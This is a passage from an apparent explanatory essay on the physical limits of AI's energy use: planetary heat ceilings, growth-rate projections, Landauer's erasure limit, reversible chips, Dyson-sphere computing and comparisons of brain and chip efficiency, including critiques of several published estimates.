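| Nuclear plant, 40% efficient | 2.5 W | 5 × 10¹⁴ W |
| Black panel, 20% efficient, on ground reflecting 30% | 1.5 W | 8 × 10¹⁴ W |
| Black panel, 20% efficient, on ground reflecting 10% | 0.5 W | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ W |
| Beam from orbit, ignoring losses at the receiver | 1 W | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W |

Even the lowest of these figures is about 140 times the world's present electricity output and 9,000 times what data centres use. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 700,000 times larger still. If physics were the only limit, AI could grow by several powers of ten on Earth, but nowhere near as much as Musk wants.

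Murphy's figure of 7 × 10¹⁵ W from solar panels on all the land now looks too high for a liveable planet. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives an added 29 W per square metre if the panels are black, more than ten times today's greenhouse forcing. This overstates the effect, because clouds account for much of the sunlight Earth reflects, and panels beneath them would not change that. But even a quarter of the added forcing would be more than twice today's. More efficient panels would help, since they need less land for the same output.

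### How soon growth would reach the ceilings

Most published work on these ceilings estimates when humanity would reach them if energy use kept growing by a fixed percentage each year. Murphy chose 2.3% a year because it gives a tenfold rise every century. Starting from 12 terawatts, he calculated on his blog that energy use would reach the limit for 20% efficient solar panels on land after 275 years. Under steady exponential growth, even large technical improvements make little difference to the date. Perfect panels would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55.

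Murphy returned to the subject in *Limits to economic growth*, published in Nature Physics, this time starting from 18 terawatts and calculating the temperature too. He used the balance equation with 33 K added for greenhouse gases. If energy use kept growing at the historical rate, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, at about the time that energy use overtook all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Murphy used this result to argue that such growth must stop, and he expected it to stop well before waste heat became a serious concern.

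Abbot, a climate scientist, and Malani, an economist, checked the calculation against the runaway limit from climate models and found that energy use would reach it in about 300 years. They also found that sunshades would hardly postpone the date. In Murphy's equation, blocking all sunlight would delay boiling by about 17 years. Slower growth would postpone the limit much more. If the population stopped growing while income and efficiency kept rising at their recent rates, energy use would rise by 0.53% a year and take more than four times as long to reach the limit.

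An earlier paper, *Sustainability* (2007), used a much stricter limit of 1 W per square metre. Over the Earth's whole surface, this is 510 terawatts, which humanity would reach in about 170 years at 2% annual growth. The paper gave the limit as 127 terawatts, to be reached within a century at the same growth rate, but that figure is 1 W per square metre of the Earth's cross-section, which is a quarter of its surface area.

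Balbi and Lingam studied Earth-like planets in general. They found that if energy use grows by 1% a year from its level in 1800, dangerous warming arrives within roughly 1,000 years. They also estimated how much power a species could use if it began at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone and heated its planet until water could no longer remain liquid. They got a Kardashev score of 0.85 to 0.9, whatever the growth rate.

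That score appears to be a mistake. A score of 0.9 means 10¹⁵ W, or about 2 W per square metre on a planet of the Earth's size, which is less than our greenhouse gases already add. Sunlight differs by roughly 900 W per square metre between the two edges of the Sun's habitable zone, and the formula converts this to a score of about 1.17. The formula gives the published range if one enters the difference as a multiple of the Earth's sunlight instead of in watts per square metre. The 6 K threshold, which corresponds to a score of 1.0, does not depend on this calculation.

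### AI's growth rate applied to all energy

Nachtrieb and Smith brought AI into these calculations in April 2026. Robert Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Steven Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. If demand starts at D₀ and grows at a rate r, it reaches a limit L after a time

t = k / r, where k = ln(L / D₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Earth's sunlight is about 8,600 times present energy use, and ln(8,600) is 9.1. Demand reaches that limit in 910 years at 1% growth (r = 0.01) and in 61 years at 15%. For the limits set by fuel running out and by the speed of light, k also depends slightly on r.

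| Limit | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 61 |
| Surface at the boiling point of water | 10.0 | 1,000 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium used up | 19.3–22.0 | 1,930 | 147 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 3,060 | 204 |
| Expansion to new stars at the speed of light | 35.5–43.6 | 4,360 | 237 |

The algebra is right, and even a vast resource does not last long under exponential growth. But the calculation starts from all the energy humanity uses (D₀ = 633 exajoules a year, or 2 × 10¹³ W) and applies the recent 15% growth rate of data centres, which use about 0.3% as much. The Earth would boil in 67 years only if the energy used for cars, steel and heating grew as fast as the energy used for AI.

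If we start from the data centres' 55 GW instead, k for Earth's sunlight is 15, so power use growing at 15% a year would take 100 years to match that sunlight. After 67 years the data centres would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ W, almost exactly as much as in the 1% example, with a forcing comparable to today's from carbon dioxide. That would be very serious within a lifetime, but it is far from boiling, and demand would have to grow 23,000-fold without a break.

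Elsewhere in the paper, Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI's electricity use will equal all other use by about 2050, starting from 1.5% of the total in 2024. That 1.5% covers all data centres, not just AI. At 15% growth for AI and 3% for the rest, the two would be equal nearer 2059.

The paper's computer simulation also treats AI and other energy uses separately, with 15% annual growth for AI and 2% for the rest. In the simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land and sea around 2100, and fusion then sustains growth until the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation does not apply the paper's boiling limit. If demand grew at 15% a year until it had used up all that deuterium, it would reach about 7.5 × 10²² W. The Earth would have to be at roughly 7,000 K to radiate that much heat, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun.

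The boiling calculation has a smaller inconsistency, since it starts from the 255 K at which the planet radiates to space but ends at 373 K on the ground. Starting from the surface temperature of 288 K lowers k from 10.0 to 9.3 and shortens the time to boiling from 67 years to 62. A more important problem is that boiling is the wrong threshold. On the paper's own assumptions, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after 27 years and the runaway greenhouse threshold after 43 to 48. Nachtrieb and Smith leave out climate change, so this damage doesn't slow growth in their model.

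They do list things that might slow AI-driven growth, such as electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data. Even so, they call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if the growth continues. Blue Origin would benefit from that step, which doesn't affect the algebra but is a reason to look closely at the 15%.

### Whether anyone would use so much

A limit on energy use matters only if demand grows enough to reach it. Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and his colleagues estimated how much energy 30 billion people with a high standard of living would need. According to Centauri Dreams, they found that it was much less than the energy in the sunlight falling on the planet, and concluded that Dyson spheres might be unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for homes, transport and industry, but less so for AI, because the number of computers people want to run need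 not depend on how many people there are.

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, argue that the Kardashev scale describes a limit rather than a path that civilisations must follow. Their "luminosity limit" is the most energy that a civilisation could get from starlight within a region of a given size. No civilisation using only starlight could quite reach it, because some energy is always lost in conversion. To exceed it, a civilisation would need to draw energy from matter directly, for instance by pulling gas off a star. The ultimate limit is the mass within reach multiplied by the square of the speed of light. This is far higher than the luminosity limit, since the Sun will radiate away less than a thousandth of its mass as light over ten billion years. Fusing the deuterium in Earth's oceans would also draw energy from matter directly, on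 a smaller scale, but the heat ceiling would limit it long before the deuterium ran short.

The paper compares these limits with ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now, which Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu had developed from consistent combinations of politics, economics and technology. In two of the scenarios, people use less energy than today. In seven, they use more but stay below Type I, with the highest using about 6 × 10¹⁴ W. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors acknowledge that the scenarios may be biased because they all keep human beings and some form of the Earth's biosphere.

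Only one scenario passes Type I, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁷ W, nearly twice the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. In this scenario, artificial intelligences spread from Mercury to the edge of the solar system, and their energy use grows by 1% a year.

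## The least energy that computing can take

With a fixed power supply, a civilisation can compute more only by raising η, the computing it gets from each joule. Physics limits η for ordinary computers. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the limit in 1961 when he concluded that any step of a computation that erases information must give off heat.

Ordinary computers constantly erase information. They overwrite their memories, and their logic gates also discard information, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which.

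### The cost of erasing a bit

The simplest memory to analyse is a single gas molecule in a box. The molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and for 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the molecule has to end up on the left without anyone checking where it started. A piston can do this by sweeping in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J per kelvin. If the piston moves slowly, adding up the work as the volume halves gives

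W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it has no more energy than before. All the work has passed into the surroundings as heat.

Erasing a bit in any other kind of memory releases at least as much heat. Erasure reduces two equally likely states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The minimum is proportional to temperature, so Gurses's figure for the 2.7 K night sky is about a hundredth of this.

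The heat is so slight that nobody measured it until 2012. Antoine Bérut and his colleagues in Lyon used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. They erased the bit by forcing the bead into one well, and calculated the heat from the bead's movements. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there. In 2014, Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test with a different kind of trap and added a control, in which they moved the particle in a similar way but left the number of possible states unchanged. They could do this with almost no net work. A Californian group later used tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory, and got a result consistent with the limit.

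### Why a FLOP takes many erasures

Today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP per joule. This is not directly comparable with 3.5 × 10²⁰, which counts single bits, because one FLOP involves many bit operations, as Sharma (2026) points out in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. The possible improvement is therefore smaller than the ratio of the two figures, which is in the tens or hundreds of millions.

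Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, attempts to convert bit erasures into FLOP. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps brings the total to 10 erasures, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts present chips at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude before reaching that limit.

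Ten erasures is close to the logical minimum for such an operation, and real circuits discard much more information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, counted about 300 transistors in an efficient circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. If a tenth of them switch each time, one multiplication at this very low precision takes 30 switches, and the control circuitry of a practical chip could raise the number to 3,000.

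The size of the gap also depends on the unit of work. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the efficiency of AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times below the thermodynamic limit, since generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10¹² FLOP. The calculation appears to compare the energy used to generate a whole token with the energy needed to erase the few bits that specify it. Nobody knows how to produce a token with so few erasures, so Forethought's figure of six and a half powers of ten is more useful for ordinary computing. Engineers are far from closing even that gap, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

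### How far present chips can improve

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors hold bits as electric charge. A CMOS chip could not work at kT ln 2 per switch even with perfect manufacturing, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that protects the bit. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Ho and colleagues use as their example, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would give about sixty errors a second, and a barrier of 60 kT about one every three months.

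Ho and colleagues therefore assume that each switch will always cost between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ J. (They give the Landauer limit itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is negligible beside that range.) They add the energy needed to charge the wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches, and V is the voltage. Each switch charges one wire, and the wires have average length L and capacitance c per metre. The second term matters because wires have not improved as transistors have. Their capacitance per metre has barely changed in fifteen years, and on present chips sending one bit to another chip takes more energy than a 16-bit operation.

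The researchers repeatedly drew a value for each quantity at random from a plausible range. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They assume that the energy an operation uses grows as the square of its precision, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The published range for the wires seems to use V where the formula has V². Using V² makes the most optimistic value ten times higher but would change the central estimate much less.

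Newer chips have not taken up much of this room for improvement. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 4 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, less than a hundredth of the central estimate. Forethought also adopts the estimate of a 200-fold improvement for present technology.

*GATE (2025)*, an economic model of AI automation, combines the same estimate with a limit on heat. It caps the energy used by computers at 1% of what the Earth radiates, or about 5 × 10²² J a year, which gives a maximum of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. That is about four trillion times the computing Google used to train Gemini Ultra, although the maximum counts 4-bit operations, which are less precise than those normally used for training. A civilisation that stayed on Earth and kept using CMOS chips could still run far more AI than exists now.

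Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies that might do better, such as optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. Of the excluded technologies, reversible computing matters most in the long run because it could also get around Landauer's limit.

### Computing without erasing

A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which come out unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original state. The gate erases no information, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy it uses.

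A long calculation made of such gates, however, fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would take as much energy as erasing them along the way. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a solution in 1973. As Works in Progress describes it, the computer runs forward to the answer, copies it and then runs backward, which undoes every intermediate step. This takes about twice as long and needs extra memory during the run, but a calculation with a trillion steps and a hundred-bit answer leaves only a hundred bits to be erased eventually.

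Correcting errors still takes energy. If noise flips a bit, the machine must erase the record of the mistake, which takes at least kT ln 2 per bit. A reversible computer can use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, but it needs some energy as long as its parts are imperfect.

Today's engineers have a more immediate reason to avoid erasure. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV² of energy as heat, where C is the capacitance, and it loses as much again when the wire discharges. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as

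E = (RC/τ) × CV²

where R is the resistance and τ the time over which the voltage rises. With τ equal to 20RC, the loss is a tenth of ½CV². The charge then flows back into the power supply for reuse, but only if the circuit still has the information needed to undo the step. If it has erased that information, it dumps the charge and loses energy on the scale of ordinary switching, which Thornton puts at about a million times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips get anywhere near kT ln 2.

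The main drawback is that the chip must run slowly to save energy. Running at half speed halves the energy per operation, and since the chip also does half as many operations a second, its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed on half the power. As Quanta Magazine (2025) noted, this suits AI, which already divides its work among many processors.

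At present prices, using more reversible chips at lower speeds would cost more than it saves. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If reversible chips cost the same, replacing one fast chip with two slow ones would save $1,500 on electricity but add $30,000 in hardware costs. The trade makes sense when power is more expensive than chips, or when no more power is available.

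Adiabatic designs have other drawbacks. Most carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. Transistors also leak current constantly, so beyond a certain point slowing the chip wastes more energy than it saves. The power supply must take energy back and return it in every cycle with little loss. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have built adiabatic test chips, none of which became a commercial product. He mainly blames losses in the inductors, the coils that store the returning energy. He proposes superconducting inductors instead, and calculates that one layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 K. An AI accelerator like the B200 would need hundreds of layers.

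The most advanced reversible chip so far is Ice River, which the London company Vaire Computing tested in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which is consistent with the 30% saving if the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. But a 1.4-fold gain on one small circuit is much smaller than the 200-fold improvement that may remain in ordinary chips. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's hardware as proof of concept.

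### Computing with the output of a star

Robert Bradbury suggested in the 1990s that a civilisation could surround its star with nested shells of computers. The innermost shell would run on starlight, the next on the waste heat of the first, and so on. He called this a "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian nesting dolls. Jason Wright, whose group searched for Dyson spheres in infrared surveys, tested the idea in 2023.

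Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, considers a shell that captures all of a star's light, uses it to compute at Landauer's limit and radiates the heat outwards at temperature T. The greatest number of erasures per second is

r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

where L is the star's output and T* its surface temperature, about 5,770 K for the Sun. The factor 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away more entropy per joule than heat passing into a body at the same temperature.

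A colder shell gets more computing from each joule, but it must be much larger. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the area needed to radiate a given power grows as 1/T⁴, so halving the temperature takes sixteen times the area. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere–like structures* (Baghram, 2024) gives calculated radii for a shell around the Sun at 3,000, 300 and 30 K. The table adds two temperatures in between and Wright's ideal rate for each. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

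| Shell temperature | Radius (AU) | Area compared with 300 K | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 K | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 8 × 10⁴⁵ | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 81 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 170 | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days |

Cooling the shell from 300 K to 30 K allows about ten times as much computing but requires 10,000 times the area. If mass grows with area, doubling the mass of a large shell increases its computing by only about 20%. Wright concludes that builders with limited materials would usually prefer small, hot shells.

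Wright also found that nesting shells doesn't increase the total rate of computation at Landauer's limit. Suppose an inner shell radiates at T₁ and an outer one at T₂. The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T*, and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. When the two are added, 1/T₁ cancels, so the total is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as for the outer shell alone. If the machinery that converts light and heat into usable energy is less than ideal, inner shells reduce the total.

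Bradbury's design could still help computers far from the limit. The energy that today's chips use per operation depends much less on temperature, so more usable energy means more computing. Each shell can reuse the energy that the shell inside it gives off as heat, because the inner shell is warmer. Wright calculates that with ideal engines, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could together use about 3.6 times the star's output. But a shell at 10 K around the Sun would have a radius of about 1,500 AU, fifty times as far out as Neptune.

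A civilisation with little material should place it as close to its star as possible. Sunlight is a hundred times stronger at a tenth of the distance, and the extra power outweighs the lower efficiency of hot computers until they are nearly as hot as the star. This would apply to any swarm that collected a millionth of the Sun's output, as Musk proposes. But present chips would overheat close to the Sun. Even at the Earth's distance, a flat panel that absorbed all the light and radiated only from its back, as in Wright's model, would settle at about 120 °C, which is above the normal operating range of a processor. The builders would need larger radiators, a more distant orbit or computers that tolerate high temperatures.

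The amount of computing a star could support depends heavily on the computers' efficiency. Sharma calculates that at 10¹² FLOP per joule, the Sun's whole output would support 3.8 × 10³⁸ FLOP per second. Computers at the limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule could do the same computation with about 10¹⁹ W, or about 75 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is still too much power to use on this planet, but it is only one part in 30 million of the Sun's output.

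### Delay in a very large computer

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, and in that time the chip goes through nearly two trillion cycles, so the parts of a computer spread around the orbit would have to work almost entirely on their own. A train of thought that needed a thousand successive messages from one side to the other would take eleven and a half days.

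This matters for a single mind that uses the power of a whole star, but hardly matters for many separate minds that each run on a compact group of computers. The single mind could also compute more by running colder, but its distant parts would then take even longer to communicate.

Capturing a millionth of the Sun's output would take a smaller structure. Collectors placed side by side in a disc at the Earth's distance from the Sun would span about 600,000 km, which light crosses in two seconds. Keeping them together would be difficult, because objects at different distances from the Sun orbit at different speeds. Even so, delay is a much weaker objection to Musk's goal than to a Matrioshka brain.

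Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, derived a still higher limit from quantum mechanics in 2000. The energy in a system limits how quickly it can change from one distinct state to another, and a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is some 3,000 times the rate of erasures that the Sun's entire output could power at 300 K. A computer operating at this limit would have to turn its entire mass into energy and run as a plasma at around a billion degrees. Power supply, errors and waste heat would limit any real machine long before it came near this rate.

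## How much computing a watt buys in brains and chips

Most estimates of how much AI a power supply could run use the human brain as a yardstick. They depend on how much power the brain uses, how many operations per second would match the brain's computing, and how much energy a chip uses per operation. Researchers know the brain's power use fairly well, but their estimates of its computing rate differ by many powers of ten.

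### The brain as a computer

The brain gets its energy mainly from glucose in the blood. Researchers can measure how fast it uses glucose and map the activity, as *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes. The usual figure for the whole brain's power use is about 20 W. A gram of glucose releases about 16 kJ when fully burned, so 20 W corresponds to about 110 grams a day. Some calculations use 10 or 12 W, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does.

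Nobody can measure a brain's computing rate in FLOP per second, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asked how many FLOP per second would let a computer do any cognitive task that a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this number.

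The most common way to estimate the brain's computing is to count signals between neurons. A neuron that fires sends a pulse to thousands of others through junctions called synapses. The physicist Max Tegmark assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, firing about once a second, which gives 10¹⁵ signals a second. At one FLOP per signal, that makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Earlier estimates of this kind differ mainly because they use different firing rates and numbers of synapses. Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible.

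Another method starts from a part of the nervous system whose work engineers can already reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. The research group AI Impacts compared signal traffic in the brain with that in computers, and estimated that the brain is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

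Thermodynamics sets an upper bound on the brain's computing, because 20 W can erase only a limited number of bits per second. In 2016 the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg calculated a bound of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, but he took the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J at body temperature. The correct value is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J, which lowers the bound to about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second.

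Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it would need more than 10²¹. Both estimates assume that the computer has the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory to use its processors fully.

These are estimates of what would be enough, and Carlsmith doubts that any single number is "equivalent" to the brain. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, since the number needed to carry the same traffic would differ from the number needed to imitate the steel structure. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a coarse model of groups of neurons, and 10⁴³ for one that followed single molecules. Neuroscientists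 cannot yet say how much of this detail matters. They have had a map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of conditions.

Sharma equates one brain with 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the middle of a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. At 20 W, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would give 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The bottom of his range, 10¹³ FLOP per second, would give 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which AI chips already exceed.

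### What chips get from a joule

Chip makers quote peak efficiency, which is the most operations a processor could perform in a second divided by its rated power. The efficiency a machine sustains on real work is lower, because processors spend time waiting for data, and memory, networks and cooling also use electricity. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, sustains 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule on a standard test with 64-bit numbers. AI needs less precision, so AI chips work with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits, which take much less energy to multiply.

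| Machine | Precision | Basis | FLOP per joule | Power for 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 64-bit | Measured | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 170 kW |
| AI hardware in 2026 (Sharma) | 16-bit or lower | Estimate of sustained use | 10¹² | 10 kW |
| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit | Maker's peak | 4 × 10¹² | 2.5 kW |
| Nvidia R200 | 4-bit | Maker's peak | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 400 W |
| Human brain | – | 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 20 W | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 20 W |

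Nvidia's peak figures are for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Many AI models don't allow this, so the B200's usable 16-bit peak is nearer 2 × 10¹². If the chip did useful work half the time, and cooling and power conversion added 30% to the power used, the figure would fall to about 8 × 10¹¹. Sharma chose 10¹² rather than measuring it, but it is about right for 16-bit work, and lower precision could raise it several times.

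The yearly improvement in efficiency depends on which chips one compares. The figures of Ho and colleagues imply about 1.45 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the H100 of 2022, without sparsity. The B200 of 2024 reaches about 2 × 10¹² on the same basis, a gain of a little under 20% a year. By Sharma's figures, 4-bit peak efficiency then fell from 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule on the B200 to 2.5 × 10¹³ on the next generation, the R200, as the power per chip roughly doubled. But his B200 figure may be twice too high, because it implies a fivefold jump in efficiency between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and halving the precision usually only doubles efficiency. If that figure is halved, the R200 is about 25% more efficient than the B200. Nvidia claims larger gains for complete racks, which have faster memory and connections.

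Two pairs of chips are weak evidence for a trend, but they are a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In the slowest of Sharma's three scenarios, sustained efficiency rises tenfold by 2035, which requires growth of 29% a year. At 20% a year, it would rise about fivefold. The other two scenarios require hundredfold and thousandfold rises. Lower precision has helped a great deal so far, but designers who have already reached 4 bits can't halve the number of bits many more times.

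### The case that energy rules superintelligence out

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) estimate the power needed to simulate a human brain using figures from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates mouse brain tissue in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons used 270 kW and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times as many, so they scale the power to 2.7 GW. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply the power by a further 30,000 to match the brain's speed.

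Their equation for the power that a superintelligence would need is

E = B × m × G × s

where B is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 W, and m is how many times more energy computers need for the same work. G is the number of human brains that the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They use m = 2.7 × 10¹³, and s = 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A machine that beat one human by this margin would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W. To beat all eight billion of us together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ W. The United States can generate about 1.2 × 10¹² W, so Stiefel and Coggan conclude that nobody will build a superintelligence without radically different hardware.

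The larger figure is 2% of the Sun's output. On these numbers, a millionth of the Sun's output would run the equivalent of about a million human brains. Musk expects the same power to run the equivalent of more than a million humanities.

The multiplier m is about four times too large even on the paper's own assumptions. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10⁸, where the paper has 9 × 10⁸. Correcting this lowers the two results to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ W, still far more than any national grid supplies.

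The choice of reference system is a much bigger problem. The Blue Brain researchers wanted to reproduce biology, so their computers used energy to model the molecules and circuits of brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan agree that an intelligent machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must perform the same amount of computation. They add that even a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail would not solve the energy problem.

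These figures imply far more computation than a brain can do. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would run at 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for eight hours to produce one second of activity, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A brain running on 20 W can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits in that second, and a single FLOP on an ordinary computer erases at least several bits. Unless the brain computes without erasing information, most of the simulation's computation comes from describing neurons on a computer, and a machine that did the brain's job another way could avoid it.

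The computers were also inefficient by present standards, achieving about 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. That is less than a tenth of El Capitan's figure and about 1/185 of Sharma's estimate for AI hardware. With Sharma's numbers, one brain-equivalent needs 10 kW, and m falls from 27 trillion to about 800. Under the equation, a machine with three times the computing of one human would then need 30 kW, the load of about ten electric kettles. A machine with three times the computing of all humanity would need 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W, or twelve times present primary energy use, so energy would still be a serious obstacle on that scale.

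But a superintelligence probably would not have to match every living brain. People spend much of their thought on the same everyday tasks, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that a group's output does not grow in proportion to its size. Their value for s also raises doubts about G. If a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's was enough to produce human technology, a machine with a few times the computing of one human might be capable of a great deal.

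AI's record so far is also evidence against their estimate. All the world's data centres together use about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ W, roughly a six-thousandth of the power needed to match a single human brain according to the published multiplier. Within that amount of power, AI systems already write working software and play chess better than any person. Stiefel and Coggan discount chess and text-writing as limited domains, and argue that clever programs lack the flexibility of real intelligence. That objection weakens as AI systems do a wider range of work on ordinary chips, although success at some tasks doesn't prove that AI can match every human ability with so little power.

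### Whether the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, also thinks the brain is extremely efficient. But in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues for a very different conclusion, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best a conventional computer of its size could do.

According to Cannell, a switch that rarely makes errors needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J), some fifty times Landauer's limit, and an ordinary wire loses a similar amount for each nanometre that a bit travels. If the brain's wiring carries 10 bits per second on average, it must use about 1 W. He treats synapses as analogue multipliers with about 8 bits of precision. A synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles to achieve that precision despite thermal noise, and he estimates that all the synapses together must use another 0.1 to 1 W. He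 puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 W, so evolution has left little room for improvement.

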